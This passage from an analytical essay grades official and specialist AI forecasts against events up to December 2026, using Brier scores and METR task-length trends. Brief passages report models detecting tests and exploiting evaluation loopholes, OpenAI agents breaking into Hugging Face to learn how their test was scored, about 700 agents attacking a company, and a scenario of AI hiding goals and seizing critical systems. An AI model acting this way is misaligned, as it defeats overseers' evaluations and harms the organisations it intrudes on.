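On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.955 and the experts' is 0.835 (lower is better), so both groups would have done far better by forecasting a 50% chance. The same people overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions that had come due, most of them not about test scores, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule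 that extended the current trend.

#### What a trend line would have given

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the network, its training data and its computing power grow. An analyst who extended that trend in 2021 would have expected much better language models within a few years, but could not have used it to predict which tasks they would be able to do.

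Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, estimated how much computing it would take to train a machine comparable to a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her 2020 estimate was 2052, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because GPT-3 and its successors had impressed her more than she expected. In 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus already expected an easier version of general AI in the late 2030s or early 2040s. But Alexander writes that after GPT-3, their estimate for one such question fell by about 20 years, rose by 15 for no clear reason, and fell again in 2022.

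The best individual forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on long-term AI risk. In August 2021 he posted a year-by-year scenario of AI up to 2026 that included popular chatbots, very expensive training runs and US controls on chip exports. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls it a "basically reasonable history" of the following four years, if somewhat garbled. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, so he is not a neutral judge, but the chatbots and export controls are matters of record.

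Kokotajlo's forecast was the closest, and he worked mostly from public material that the council's analysts also had. It is hard to tell from a single post whether he was skilled or lucky, since many people were writing about AI's future and readers remember the forecast that came true. The analysts couldn't have read his post, which appeared five months after *Global Trends 2040*, but they could have read Metaculus, Cotra's draft and the 2016 survey of researchers, and printed the three dates side by side in place of "unclear". On accuracy alone, the council has a fair defence, because paid forecasters whose predictions were scored gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years, so its analysts' failure to foresee it was ordinary.

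### Forecasts one year ahead

Shorter horizons are easier to forecast. The investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues end each annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grade them in the next edition. They counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions, a success rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for partial hits. Of the ten 2025 predictions, graded since, only two were hits and five were partial hits.

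Benaich's team chose its own questions and grades its own answers, so these rates cannot be compared directly with the Japanese surveys or with Kott and Perconti's 76%. Kurzweil's 86% shows how generous self-grading can be, though Benaich's team at least publishes a reason for each verdict. The team says the common fault in its misses is timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade dispute within a year. It marked that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

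In autumn 2020, the State of AI Report team predicted that transformers, the networks behind language models, would replace older designs in computer vision. Its *The Calls We Got Right* records that Google researchers soon showed they could. People outside government were therefore saying in print that one design was spreading from task to task six months before the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040*, which charted separate systems for separate tasks.

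Specialists can forecast AI progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not typical of the field.

### Specialists' dates since 2025

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 it published the scenario *AI 2027*, which described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group has since publicly moved its dates both earlier and later.

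- In December 2025 a new version of its model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).
- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%.
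- In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains.
- In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029.

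The last change came from a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Several extrapolations of recent trends that assume no further acceleration now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

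So a group that focuses almost entirely on this subject, and had a detailed model, was surprised within one quarter. Other specialists revised their views in the same direction that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, and many sceptics.

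A much broader panel still gave far later dates in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Here AGI means a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost.

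That panel may have underestimated AI progress again. The organisers also asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

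## Errors that recur and what causes them

Almost every forecaster underestimated AI progress after 2020, so one wrong forecast is weak evidence about how governments write outlooks. A mistake repeated in reports written years apart is stronger evidence. Ten reports contain enough about AI to test for six such mistakes. They are the *Global Trends* editions of 2000, 2008, 2012 and 2021 (counting SRI's background paper as part of the 2008 edition), the two White House reports of 2016 on AI and on jobs, and the reports by JASON, the House of Lords, the OECD and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Japanese surveys and China's plan consist of topics and targets, which need different tests. The British series and the other *Global Trends* editions each contain only one or two statements about AI, too few to judge them by.

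| Error | How to spot it | Reports, out of ten | Exception | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting the technology in fashion | The pages on computing give first place to something already popular, and AI turns out to matter more | 2 (2008 and 2012 editions) | The 2000 edition backed the internet and was right | Too slow on AI, too fast on the favourite |
| Expecting manual work to go first | The writers name service, farm, factory or low-paid workers as the most exposed | 3 (2008 and 2012 editions, White House jobs report) | The House of Lords' scenario | Too fast on robots, too slow on office software |
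| Treating AI as an obstacle or a helper | Each sentence that names AI is really about something else, such as robots or data | 2 (2008 and 2012 editions) | *Global Trends 2040* has a section on AI | Too slow |
| Missing the mechanism | No passage asks what current methods would do with far more computing power | 10 | None; JASON came closest | Too slow |
| Wording that cannot fail | The main statement about AI's future abilities has no date or no probability | 7 | SRI's paper and the White House report on AI | No direction |
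| Rare updates | At least three years pass between editions, or the writers plan no further edition | 10 | The International AI Safety Report, which is outside the ten | Too slow when progress speeds up |

### The errors in the reports

The fashion error and the habit of treating AI as a helper occur in the same two editions, so they may be one mistake. The 2008 edition has a chart of nine technology breakthroughs that could arrive by 2025. The first is "ubiquitous computing", which means tags and sensors that connect food packages, furniture and paper documents to the internet. AI appears only in the entry on service robots, as a possible component and as a barrier, where the National Intelligence Council lists "portable power sources and especially artificial intelligence". An official reading the chart would have learned that weak AI was holding robots back, but would have had no reason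 to consider what more capable AI might do outside robotics.

Forecasts that followed fashion were sometimes right. In 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, the National Intelligence Council wrote that most experts considered the information technology revolution the most significant global change since the Industrial Revolution. Its claims about cheap devices held up well. The House of Lords went against fashion in 2018 by advising Britain to look beyond deep learning, and missed where the progress would come from. In 2008 and 2012, the analysts erred by letting current popularity decide which technologies deserved attention for the next seventeen or eighteen years. Popular technologies also attract inflated estimates. In 2021 the council quoted an estimate of 64 billion connected devices by 2025, about three times the 21 billion that the market research firm IoT Analytics counted.

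Expecting machines to replace manual workers first was probably the easiest error to avoid. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but much harder to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The White House economists expected dexterity to protect workers, which fits the paradox, but they still took low pay as the main sign of an exposed job. In the House of Lords' scenario, by contrast, machines read X-rays and serve bank customers.

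Nobody writing in 2000 or 2008 can fairly be blamed for missing the effect of larger models trained with more computing power. The seven reports published from October 2016 onwards can fairly be judged on this, and all seven missed it, although JASON's scientists had the information they needed to anticipate it. The failure is harder to excuse in *Global Trends 2040* and the National Security Commission's final report, because both came out in March 2021, after OpenAI had published both GPT-3 and a trend linking computing power to better language models.

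Outside critics have complained about vague wording longer than about any other error. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state and national security adviser, described policymaking as making complicated bets about the future and asked for "the relevant betting odds". Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) use this request in *Geopolitical Forecasting How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* to argue that forecasting in the US government is still underdeveloped and that officials traditionally rely on experts' qualitative judgment. European officials also use vague wording. An EU outlook to 2030 on the European Commission's website describes one class of trends as "uncertain certainties", a label that fits any outcome.

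Some writers deliberately leave out probabilities and describe a range of possible futures, focusing on how much each would matter. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* presents this as a way to avoid some of the errors people make with probabilities, but warns that it remains open to many biases. The four US scenarios of 2008 illustrate this problem. They all concern geopolitics, the environment or resources, so taking every one seriously would not have led a reader to consider AI.

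Infrequent updates do more harm when the subject changes quickly. The US editions came out three to four years apart, and each moved the end date forward by five years, the interval that ODNI (2008) gave for the series. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which amounts to more than hundredfold growth in four years. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow about ten-thousandfold if that pace held. A population forecast can wait four years for revision, but the council revised its AI forecasts on the same schedule. The six other reports had no fixed date for a new edition.

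### Causes inside governments

The US analysts knew that they tended to underestimate technology. In 2000 the National Intelligence Council wrote that few people fifteen years earlier had predicted how much information technology would matter. In 2008, in a box on the lessons of past forecasts, it wrote that it had "oftentimes underestimated" the impact of technological change. The 2012 edition included the reviewers' finding about rates of change. But the council did not turn these admissions into a rule, such as widening every technology range or putting a probability on an early arrival. The 2008 admission appears in a paragraph arguing that rivalry between states has caused more upheaval than technology has.

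The 2008 analysts also based their expectations of how quickly technologies spread on the energy sector. They cited a study which found that a new energy production technology takes 25 years on average to become widely adopted, mainly because it requires new infrastructure. That is a sensible rule for power stations, but ChatGPT spread within months because its users already had phones, computers and the internet.

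Little research exists on why long-range intelligence forecasts go wrong, as Wirtz and George complained in Political Science Quarterly, so the explanations below are hypotheses. The best available way to check them is to see whether each fits the pattern of errors.

#### Consensus and shared opinions

When many people must approve a text, they tend to remove claims that only some of them believe. The National Foreign Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the US intelligence agencies, approved the 2000 edition. For the 2008 edition, the analysts circulated several drafts among the participants. Japanese organisers made agreement an explicit aim. Yoda (2010), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, points out that writers on the Japanese surveys use "consensus" to mean both a shared judgment and solidarity behind a goal. Solidarity helps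 a ministry that wants companies to invest in the fax machine, but it doesn't make a predicted date more accurate.

Consensus drafting can be at most part of the explanation for the vague wording and the absence of early dates for AI. JASON's scientists had no agencies to satisfy, and they were just as vague about AGI.

The choice of experts fits the evidence better. Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, wrote in 2021 that secret information is hardly any help when looking more than about a year ahead, so the analysts must consult outsiders. For the 2017 edition they interviewed 2,500 people from 35 countries, according to New Security Beat. That is an impressive number, but it helps much less if the people share the same mistaken view. Suppose each person's estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of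 ρ. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding more people shrinks the second term in the bracket but not the first. With a correlation of 0.1, the opinions of 2,500 people are about as informative as ten independent opinions, and with a correlation of 0.3, about as informative as three. Nobody has measured the correlation for these interviews, so these figures only illustrate how little independent information a large number of people can provide.

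The way experts were selected made them likely to share views. The 2008 chart of nine breakthroughs credits two consulting firms, SRI and Toffler Associates, as its sources. In the Japanese survey of 1997, Yoda reports, fourteen panels of about five to ten members each chose the topics and then selected the experts who would answer. The first questionnaire went to 4,868 people and 4,220 replied, but a panel with no interest in AI was unlikely to send it to many people who were interested. A similar arrangement may explain why none of the 832 topics in the 2010 survey named AI.

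*Alternative Worlds*, in the conservative Claremont Review of Books, makes a comparable complaint about politics. It argues that successive *Global Trends* editions extrapolate towards a future "of which most American intellectuals believe and approve", with American power in decline. The complaint is partly fair as a description of method, but it does not concern AI.

#### Caution and political pressure

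Officials may also leave out developments that sound like science fiction. Michael Horowitz made a related criticism of the 2000 edition in The Washington Times (2012). He said that its writers knew non-state groups were becoming more dangerous but lacked the imagination to see where that would lead, nine months before the attacks of September 11. (The newspaper goes too far when it reports that the edition did not mention the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. The council expected attackers of many kinds, including non-state groups, to threaten the US homeland by unconventional means.)

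Fear of seeming fanciful only partly explains the errors about AI. The 2008 chart includes powered suits that give the wearer "superhuman strength and endurance" and implants that improve memory, so its analysts were not avoiding science fiction in general. They could picture a machine attached to a body more easily than a program that writes. Caution helps explain the statements about AGI from 2016 onwards, because White House officials cited the field's history of failed promises as a reason to doubt early dates.

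In an article excerpted by The Monkey Cage, Horowitz and Tetlock write that the National Intelligence Council's analysts work under "political pressures and intellectual constraints". Analysts must also have their text cleared, and US intelligence agencies may not recommend policy, according to a summary of the council's 2021 edition. The ban on recommending policy may contribute to vagueness, because analysts who cannot tell policymakers what to do have less need to decide when they should do it. But no published evidence shows that a superior or a politician removed or softened a forecast about AI. The best-documented political dispute, over the closure of the US series, was about climate change.

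#### No duty to look back

No rule requires outlook writers to compare an old outlook with what later happened. The closest is the US directive on analytic standards, which calls for analysts to state how their major judgments differ from those in earlier published work. They can do this by comparing the two texts, without checking whether the earlier one was right.

*Global Trends 2015* is a partial exception. Its list of changes since the 1997 edition includes the council's admission that it had not foreseen the financial crisis of 1997–98, which is more candid than most official reports. But the council chose which errors to list, and it included no failed technology forecasts. The 2008 edition has a full page comparing it with its predecessor, mainly on American dominance, energy and the risk of sudden breaks.

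Before the 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, the council ordered an academic study of all four earlier editions to find "persistent blind spots and biases", according to National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers named six subjects that needed more work, including ideology and the role of the United States, but not technology. Outsiders could not check the reasoning at the time because the full study was not yet available, as Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* pointed out. The council left readers to judge how well the new edition had met the criticisms.

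Japan is the stronger exception, since its organisers regularly judge old topics one by one. But their results are less solid than a single percentage suggests. In 1994, a panel found that 84% of the 1977 survey's 641 topics had been fully or partly realised. Yoda and Cuhls both give 68%, from a check made about ten years later, a difference of about 100 topics. A topic realised by 1994 should still have counted as realised, so either the panels judged differently or the counting rules had changed.

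Another reason for care, Yoda suggests, is that practitioners who assess their own surveys may be "biased towards being too positive to look good". The remark carries extra weight because Yoda worked at the institute that had helped run the surveys since the 1980s. The scientists and engineers participating in Yoda's study did not think the exercises had much influence on policy, and Cuhls reports that Japanese policymakers had drawn criticism for not knowing about the surveys at all. Forecasters are unlikely to be embarrassed by errors in forecasts that nobody reads.

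The Japanese checks also come too late to correct forecasts about AI. NISTEP judged the 1992 topics in 2009, and by then the panels had almost stopped writing topics about AI. In *Why intelligence based foresight has lacked impact*, Meyer wants analysts to agree on what good foresight looks like and to challenge poor foresight openly. That would be quicker than waiting twenty years for a panel, but it depends on colleagues' willingness to criticise one another.

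### Whether anyone could have forecast the jumps

Governments may have written ordinary reports about a technology that advanced in jumps nobody could have forecast, which would make most of these causes unnecessary to explain the errors. Horowitz and Tetlock cite research in which most experts barely beat chance when forecasting events five years ahead, and they doubt that anyone can do much better than chance at fifteen to twenty years. CIA's *Limits of Prediction* reports that people's predictions are on average not much better than chance or simple statistical models. Forecasters with money at stake predicted AI test scores badly, and specialists at the AI Futures Project were surprised within a single quarter.

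This is a strong defence of leaving out dates but a poor one of giving them confidently. A forecaster who really could not tell whether broad human-level AI would arrive within 20 years had no basis for calling it "very unlikely". If the White House had written 30% in 2016 instead, and such a machine arrives by October 2036, the forecast would score 0.49, against 0.766 for the letter's wording (lower is better). If none arrives, the 30% forecast would do worse, but by a smaller margin, scoring 0.09 against 0.016.

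The rival explanation also doesn't account for all the information available at the time. In 2012, AI researchers could have given officials dates, and their short-range forecasts from 2016 showed some skill. Officials could also have used simple statistical models, which the CIA article treats as a low standard.

The difficulty of predicting AI does not excuse vague wording or rare updates. Forecasters can use probabilities to express uncertainty, and reports on less predictable technologies need revising sooner. The difficulty only partly excuses the belief that manual work would be automated first. Moravec's observation was public, but most AI researchers also expected too much of robots and too little of language models. Failing to identify the mechanism behind AI progress is excusable before 2017, doubtfully so in the reports of 2017 to 2019, and hard to excuse in March 2021.

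The weakest criticisms are that the outlooks followed fashion and that they treated AI as a supporting technology. In 2008 hardly anyone outside a small community expected AI to outgrow the internet of things, and the ImageNet result came too late for the 2012 edition. It is still fair to criticize the analysts for putting no probability on a major advance in AI.

Nearly all the official errors about AI software underestimated the pace of progress, whereas unpredictable jumps might be expected to produce errors in both directions. This pattern suggests a bias that officials could correct, but the reports all faced the same surprise, the rise of large language models, so ten forecasts that were too slow may provide little more evidence than one.

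The sample is also small, and its reports are closely related. Eight of the ten are American, and four come from a single council. John Holdren and Megan Smith signed both White House reports, which came out two months apart. Seven of the ten appeared between October 2016 and March 2021. The rules in the table also come from reading these same reports with the outcome already known. A stricter test would apply them unchanged to outlooks not used to write them, such as those of South Korea or Finland.

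## How far to trust an official AI outlook published now

Most official AI outlooks in use today extend to 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully. Readers can still compare their early claims with events up to December 2026 and examine their methods. Six checks cover most of the weaknesses found in the older reports.

1. Find the date on which the evidence stops, which may be long before publication. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the office that advises UK ministers on science, describes AI as it stood in October 2023, but the office did not publish the scenarios until April 2025.

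2. List the claims that can be scored, with the starting date and success rate behind each number. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the software tasks that AI could complete in 2025 at both 30 minutes and 2.5 hours. Both figures are right, because AI succeeded at the shorter tasks about 80% of the time and at the longer ones about half the time. They also write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and elsewhere that it could grow about 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, those figures correspond to three years and five years, so they probably start from different dates.

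3. Look for probabilities. Without them, a set of scenarios shows what could happen and leaves the reader to guess which case to prepare for.

4. Read the fastest case, then look for a serious forecaster who expects something faster. If one exists, the outlook leaves out a future that somebody well informed is worried about.

5. See how often the writers publish, and whether they go back over the claims in their last edition one by one. A list of new developments is only an update, and writers can produce one without admitting any error.

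6. Decide separately whether to rely on the direction of change, the list of risks and the timing.

### The International AI Safety Report and the OECD's scenarios

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is easiest to check on software tasks. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if task length kept doubling every seven months, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate. On 8 May 2026, METR measured a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. The 2030 projection now looks slow, but it is still open because METR's 27-hour figure from November is for a 50% success rate.

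The report includes a few probabilities from surveys of forecasters. AI forecasting specialists gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. Superforecasters gave 8%. METR's November estimate for one company, Anthropic, was about twice the earlier pace. If the threefold speed-up happens, the specialists' Brier score will be 0.64 and the superforecasters' 0.846. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.006.

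Other experts gave even odds that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. A forecast of even odds gets the same score whether or not the event happens, but 2030 now looks late, since Williams reports that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The passage on testing has held up best. Bengio and colleagues reported that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was scored. The evidence on jobs that they summarized, which showed no effect on total employment but weaker demand for beginners in some occupations exposed to AI, also fits the 2026 payroll data.

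Their statement on loss of control is harder to judge. They define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The July break-in does not meet that definition, since most of the activity stopped within days. But the statement covered the models of 2025, so an official reading it in December 2026 cannot apply it to models released since.

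The four scenarios in the report come from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper that carries the notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. Each scenario has a historical parallel:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support.
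- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. AI is a useful assistant that can work on longer tasks but cannot reliably learn new skills.
- Progress continues, as it did for decades in computer chips. AI does many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, as it did in DNA sequencing. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, and robots still lag.

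Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and assign them no probabilities. The stalled scenario, in which gains stop after 2025, is now known to be false. In the next scenario, progress slows after 2025. Nothing in the 2026 record shows a slowdown, although one could still come. A reader who gave each scenario a 25% chance in February should by now put most of the probability on the two faster ones.

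### The UK scenarios, old and new

GO-Science built its 2023 scenarios from five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation) and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each. It drew on more than 70 experts and did the work quickly, ahead of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It warned that parts of the work might soon become dated.

The scenario with the least capable AI was the first to become outdated. It described AI in 2030 that improves gradually and is limited to "call and response" under human oversight, answering when asked and then waiting. Software agents that write, run and test code without waiting for each instruction were already on sale when the office published the scenarios.

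GO-Science did better in a short list of changes that it considered more certain. It expected models to keep improving as developers used more computing power and data, a mechanism that all ten of the older reports missed. It also expected a few companies to stay at or near the front. Both expectations have held so far.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the old set of scenarios in June 2026 with five new ones, grouped by how fast AI improves. It uses sources consulted up to 20 May.

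In the slowest group, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and does checkable work that would take an experienced person days, but it remains weak at new ideas and open-ended tasks. Much of this is already true in late 2026. METR's 27-hour task length is more than three working days, and AI has produced new ideas, at least in mathematics. GO-Science could reply that mathematics is checkable and that METR's figure requires only a 50% success rate. In the "Slow Burn" scenario, agents in 2030 misbehave by doing things like deleting emails and documents, but about 700 agents attacked an outside company a month after publication.

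In the middle group, AI completes tasks that could take a person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. AI would reach that length around September 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2028 if it is seven months. The scenario also requires AI to do most of what a remote worker does, which METR's software and research tasks do not measure.

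In the fastest scenario, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, hides goals it picked up in training, and controls critical systems. No older report has a fast scenario nearly this serious. Some specialists still expect faster progress, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. A department that tested its plans against all five scenarios would not have tested them against AI this capable arriving in 2027 or 2028. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put a comparable milestone around 2050, so 2029 was already an early date to choose.

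GO-Science left the likelihood of each scenario out of scope, so its users have had to judge it for themselves. The UK health department needed such a judgment in order to plan. When it adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only the three in which AI is most advanced.

### Assessments with shorter horizons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based on tests rather than scenarios. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 December 2025 and describes two years of government-led testing, covering hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

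AISI has kept revising its figures since. In 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks models can do unaided had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Few official bodies report that their own trend line was too low. In December AISI admitted that models had also defeated its hardest simulated network much sooner than it expected.

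The United Nations added its own outlook in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The break-in happened that month, so the warning describes a present problem more than it forecasts one. The panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for a meeting in May 2027, and briefs on fast-moving issues before then.

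Two other national series contain few forecasts that can be scored. *Foresight on AI*, a 2025 report by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, mostly describes things that AI "could" do. One of them, that agents could act as personal assistants with little guidance, has largely come true. The US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, most recently in March 2026. In the 2025 edition, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That judgment includes a date and a probability term from the official scale, but it is about China's intentions rather than what AI will be able to do.

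| Outlook | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Software tasks of several hours at 80% success by 2027 | Overtaken in May 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Software tasks of several days at 80% success by 2030 | Open, probably too slow |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Models find loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected | Supported by the July break-in |
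| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Out of date as a guide to current models |
| OECD working paper, 2026 | In the stalled scenario, gains stop after 2025 | False |
| GO-Science, 2024 | In the slowest case, AI in 2030 only answers requests | Overtaken in 2025 |
| GO-Science, 2026 | In the slowest case, AI in 2030 does days of checkable work | Largely overtaken in November 2026 |
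| GO-Science, 2026 | In the fastest case, AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Open; some specialists expect it sooner |
| AISI, 2026 | The length of hacking tasks doubles every few months | Holding |
| UN panel, 2026 | Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities | Supported by the July break-in |

### How quickly an outlook ages

The age that matters runs from the date the evidence stops to the day somebody uses the outlook. If task length doubles every *D* months, then over *A* months it grows by a factor of

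2^(A/D)

If the evidence in a report stops six months before publication and an official uses the report a year after publication, the evidence is 18 months old. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled five times by then, from one hour in the report to 32 hours. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would have grown from one hour to about 6 hours.

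The same calculation for two real outlooks, as an official would find them on 5 December 2026, gives smaller numbers.

| Outlook | Evidence stops | Age in months | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | End of November 2025 | 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | 20 May 2026 | 6.5 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |

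The International AI Safety Report gives a time horizon of 2.5 hours at 50% success. Ten times that is 25 hours, and METR's November figure was up to 27, so the method seems to work well. But it does badly with the figure GO-Science quotes from METR, 12 hours for February 2026. Nine months of growth at the fast pace gives 68 hours, two and a half times METR's November figure.

The likely reason is that METR used a new and harder set of tasks in November, so its figures from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. Errors in the human timings add uncertainty. The calculation can show whether a report is out of date by a factor of 3 or a factor of 30, but it cannot replace a new measurement.

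How far to trust an outlook also depends on the doubling time it assumes for the length of tasks AI can complete. GO-Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a factor of 180 in 23 months, or one doubling every three months, yet the annex to the same document gives seven months. The starting point makes progress look faster than it was, because METR's estimate for GPT-4, released a year earlier, was also about four or five minutes. Counting from GPT-4, the doubling time is between four and five months. Either way, the seven-month figure was out of date when GO-Science published it.

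The pace may change again. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculated that task length was growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. METR had seen no slowdown by November.

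Task length also measures only one kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress clearly accelerated on several measures, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that the tasks leave out the incomplete information and coordination with others that are common in real software jobs.

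The factor of 32 in task length applies to a report's figures on software and similar checkable work. It does not mean 32 times as many lost jobs or cyberattacks. A report's account of hospital regulation or electricity supply goes out of date much more slowly.

### What has improved since the older reports

The recent outlooks avoid several of the old mistakes. They treat AI as the main subject, discuss what more computing power would do to current methods, and anticipate that desk work will change before manual work. In "Take-Off", for example, jobs with a large physical component are comparatively stable. Each set of scenarios also includes a case in which progress speeds up sharply.

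The advisers are also better chosen. GO-Science consulted Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, whose 2011 forecast looks like the best of its period.

They also update faster than the US council did. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio and two of the report's lead writers explain why they decided to publish Key Updates between editions. The first two came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

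The grading of past outlooks has improved much less. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report reviews the previous year's outlook in one paragraph, which states that developments had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress outlined there but doesn't identify which claims came true.

GO-Science published a table that matches each new scenario with an old one and explains the changes. For example, "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The explanation is honest, but the office also changed the meaning of its scores. A capability score of 1 used to mean systems that only answer requests, and now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A reader who compares the scores without noticing the change will think the office has become more pessimistic about AI's progress.

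Investors set a higher standard here. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, again published predictions and graded the earlier ones.

### What to rely on

These outlooks deserve trust on the direction of change. All of them describe AI as becoming more capable and more autonomous, and the evidence up to December 2026 strongly supports this. That is a modest achievement, though, because simply extending the trend would have given the same forecast.

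The lists of risks in official outlooks are good starting points, as long as the reader checks what each outlook deliberately omits. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks that arise with the most advanced systems. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and their absence in 2026 does not mean those dangers have passed. GO-Science leaves out any action by the UK government, so every scenario is harsher than it would be if ministers responded.

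Timing is the weakest part of a current official outlook, as it was in the older reports. A planner should compare the outlook's capability figures with the latest measurements from METR or AISI and use the newer ones. If there are no newer figures, the ageing formula gives a rough correction. The planner should also test any decision that takes years to carry out, such as training auditors or replacing old computer systems, against a date earlier than the fastest official case. For GO-Science's scenarios, that date is 2027.

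Agreement between the outlooks adds less confidence than it seems to, because they share contributors and sources. The OECD's scenarios appear in the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is partly based in AISI, and AISI worked with GO-Science on the new UK scenarios. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, advised GO-Science, and at least four of its other advisers wrote for or reviewed the International AI Safety Report. Both GO-Science and Bengio and colleagues took the seven-month doubling time from METR's first paper, and both fell behind actual progress within the year.

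### Official bodies, companies and private forecasters

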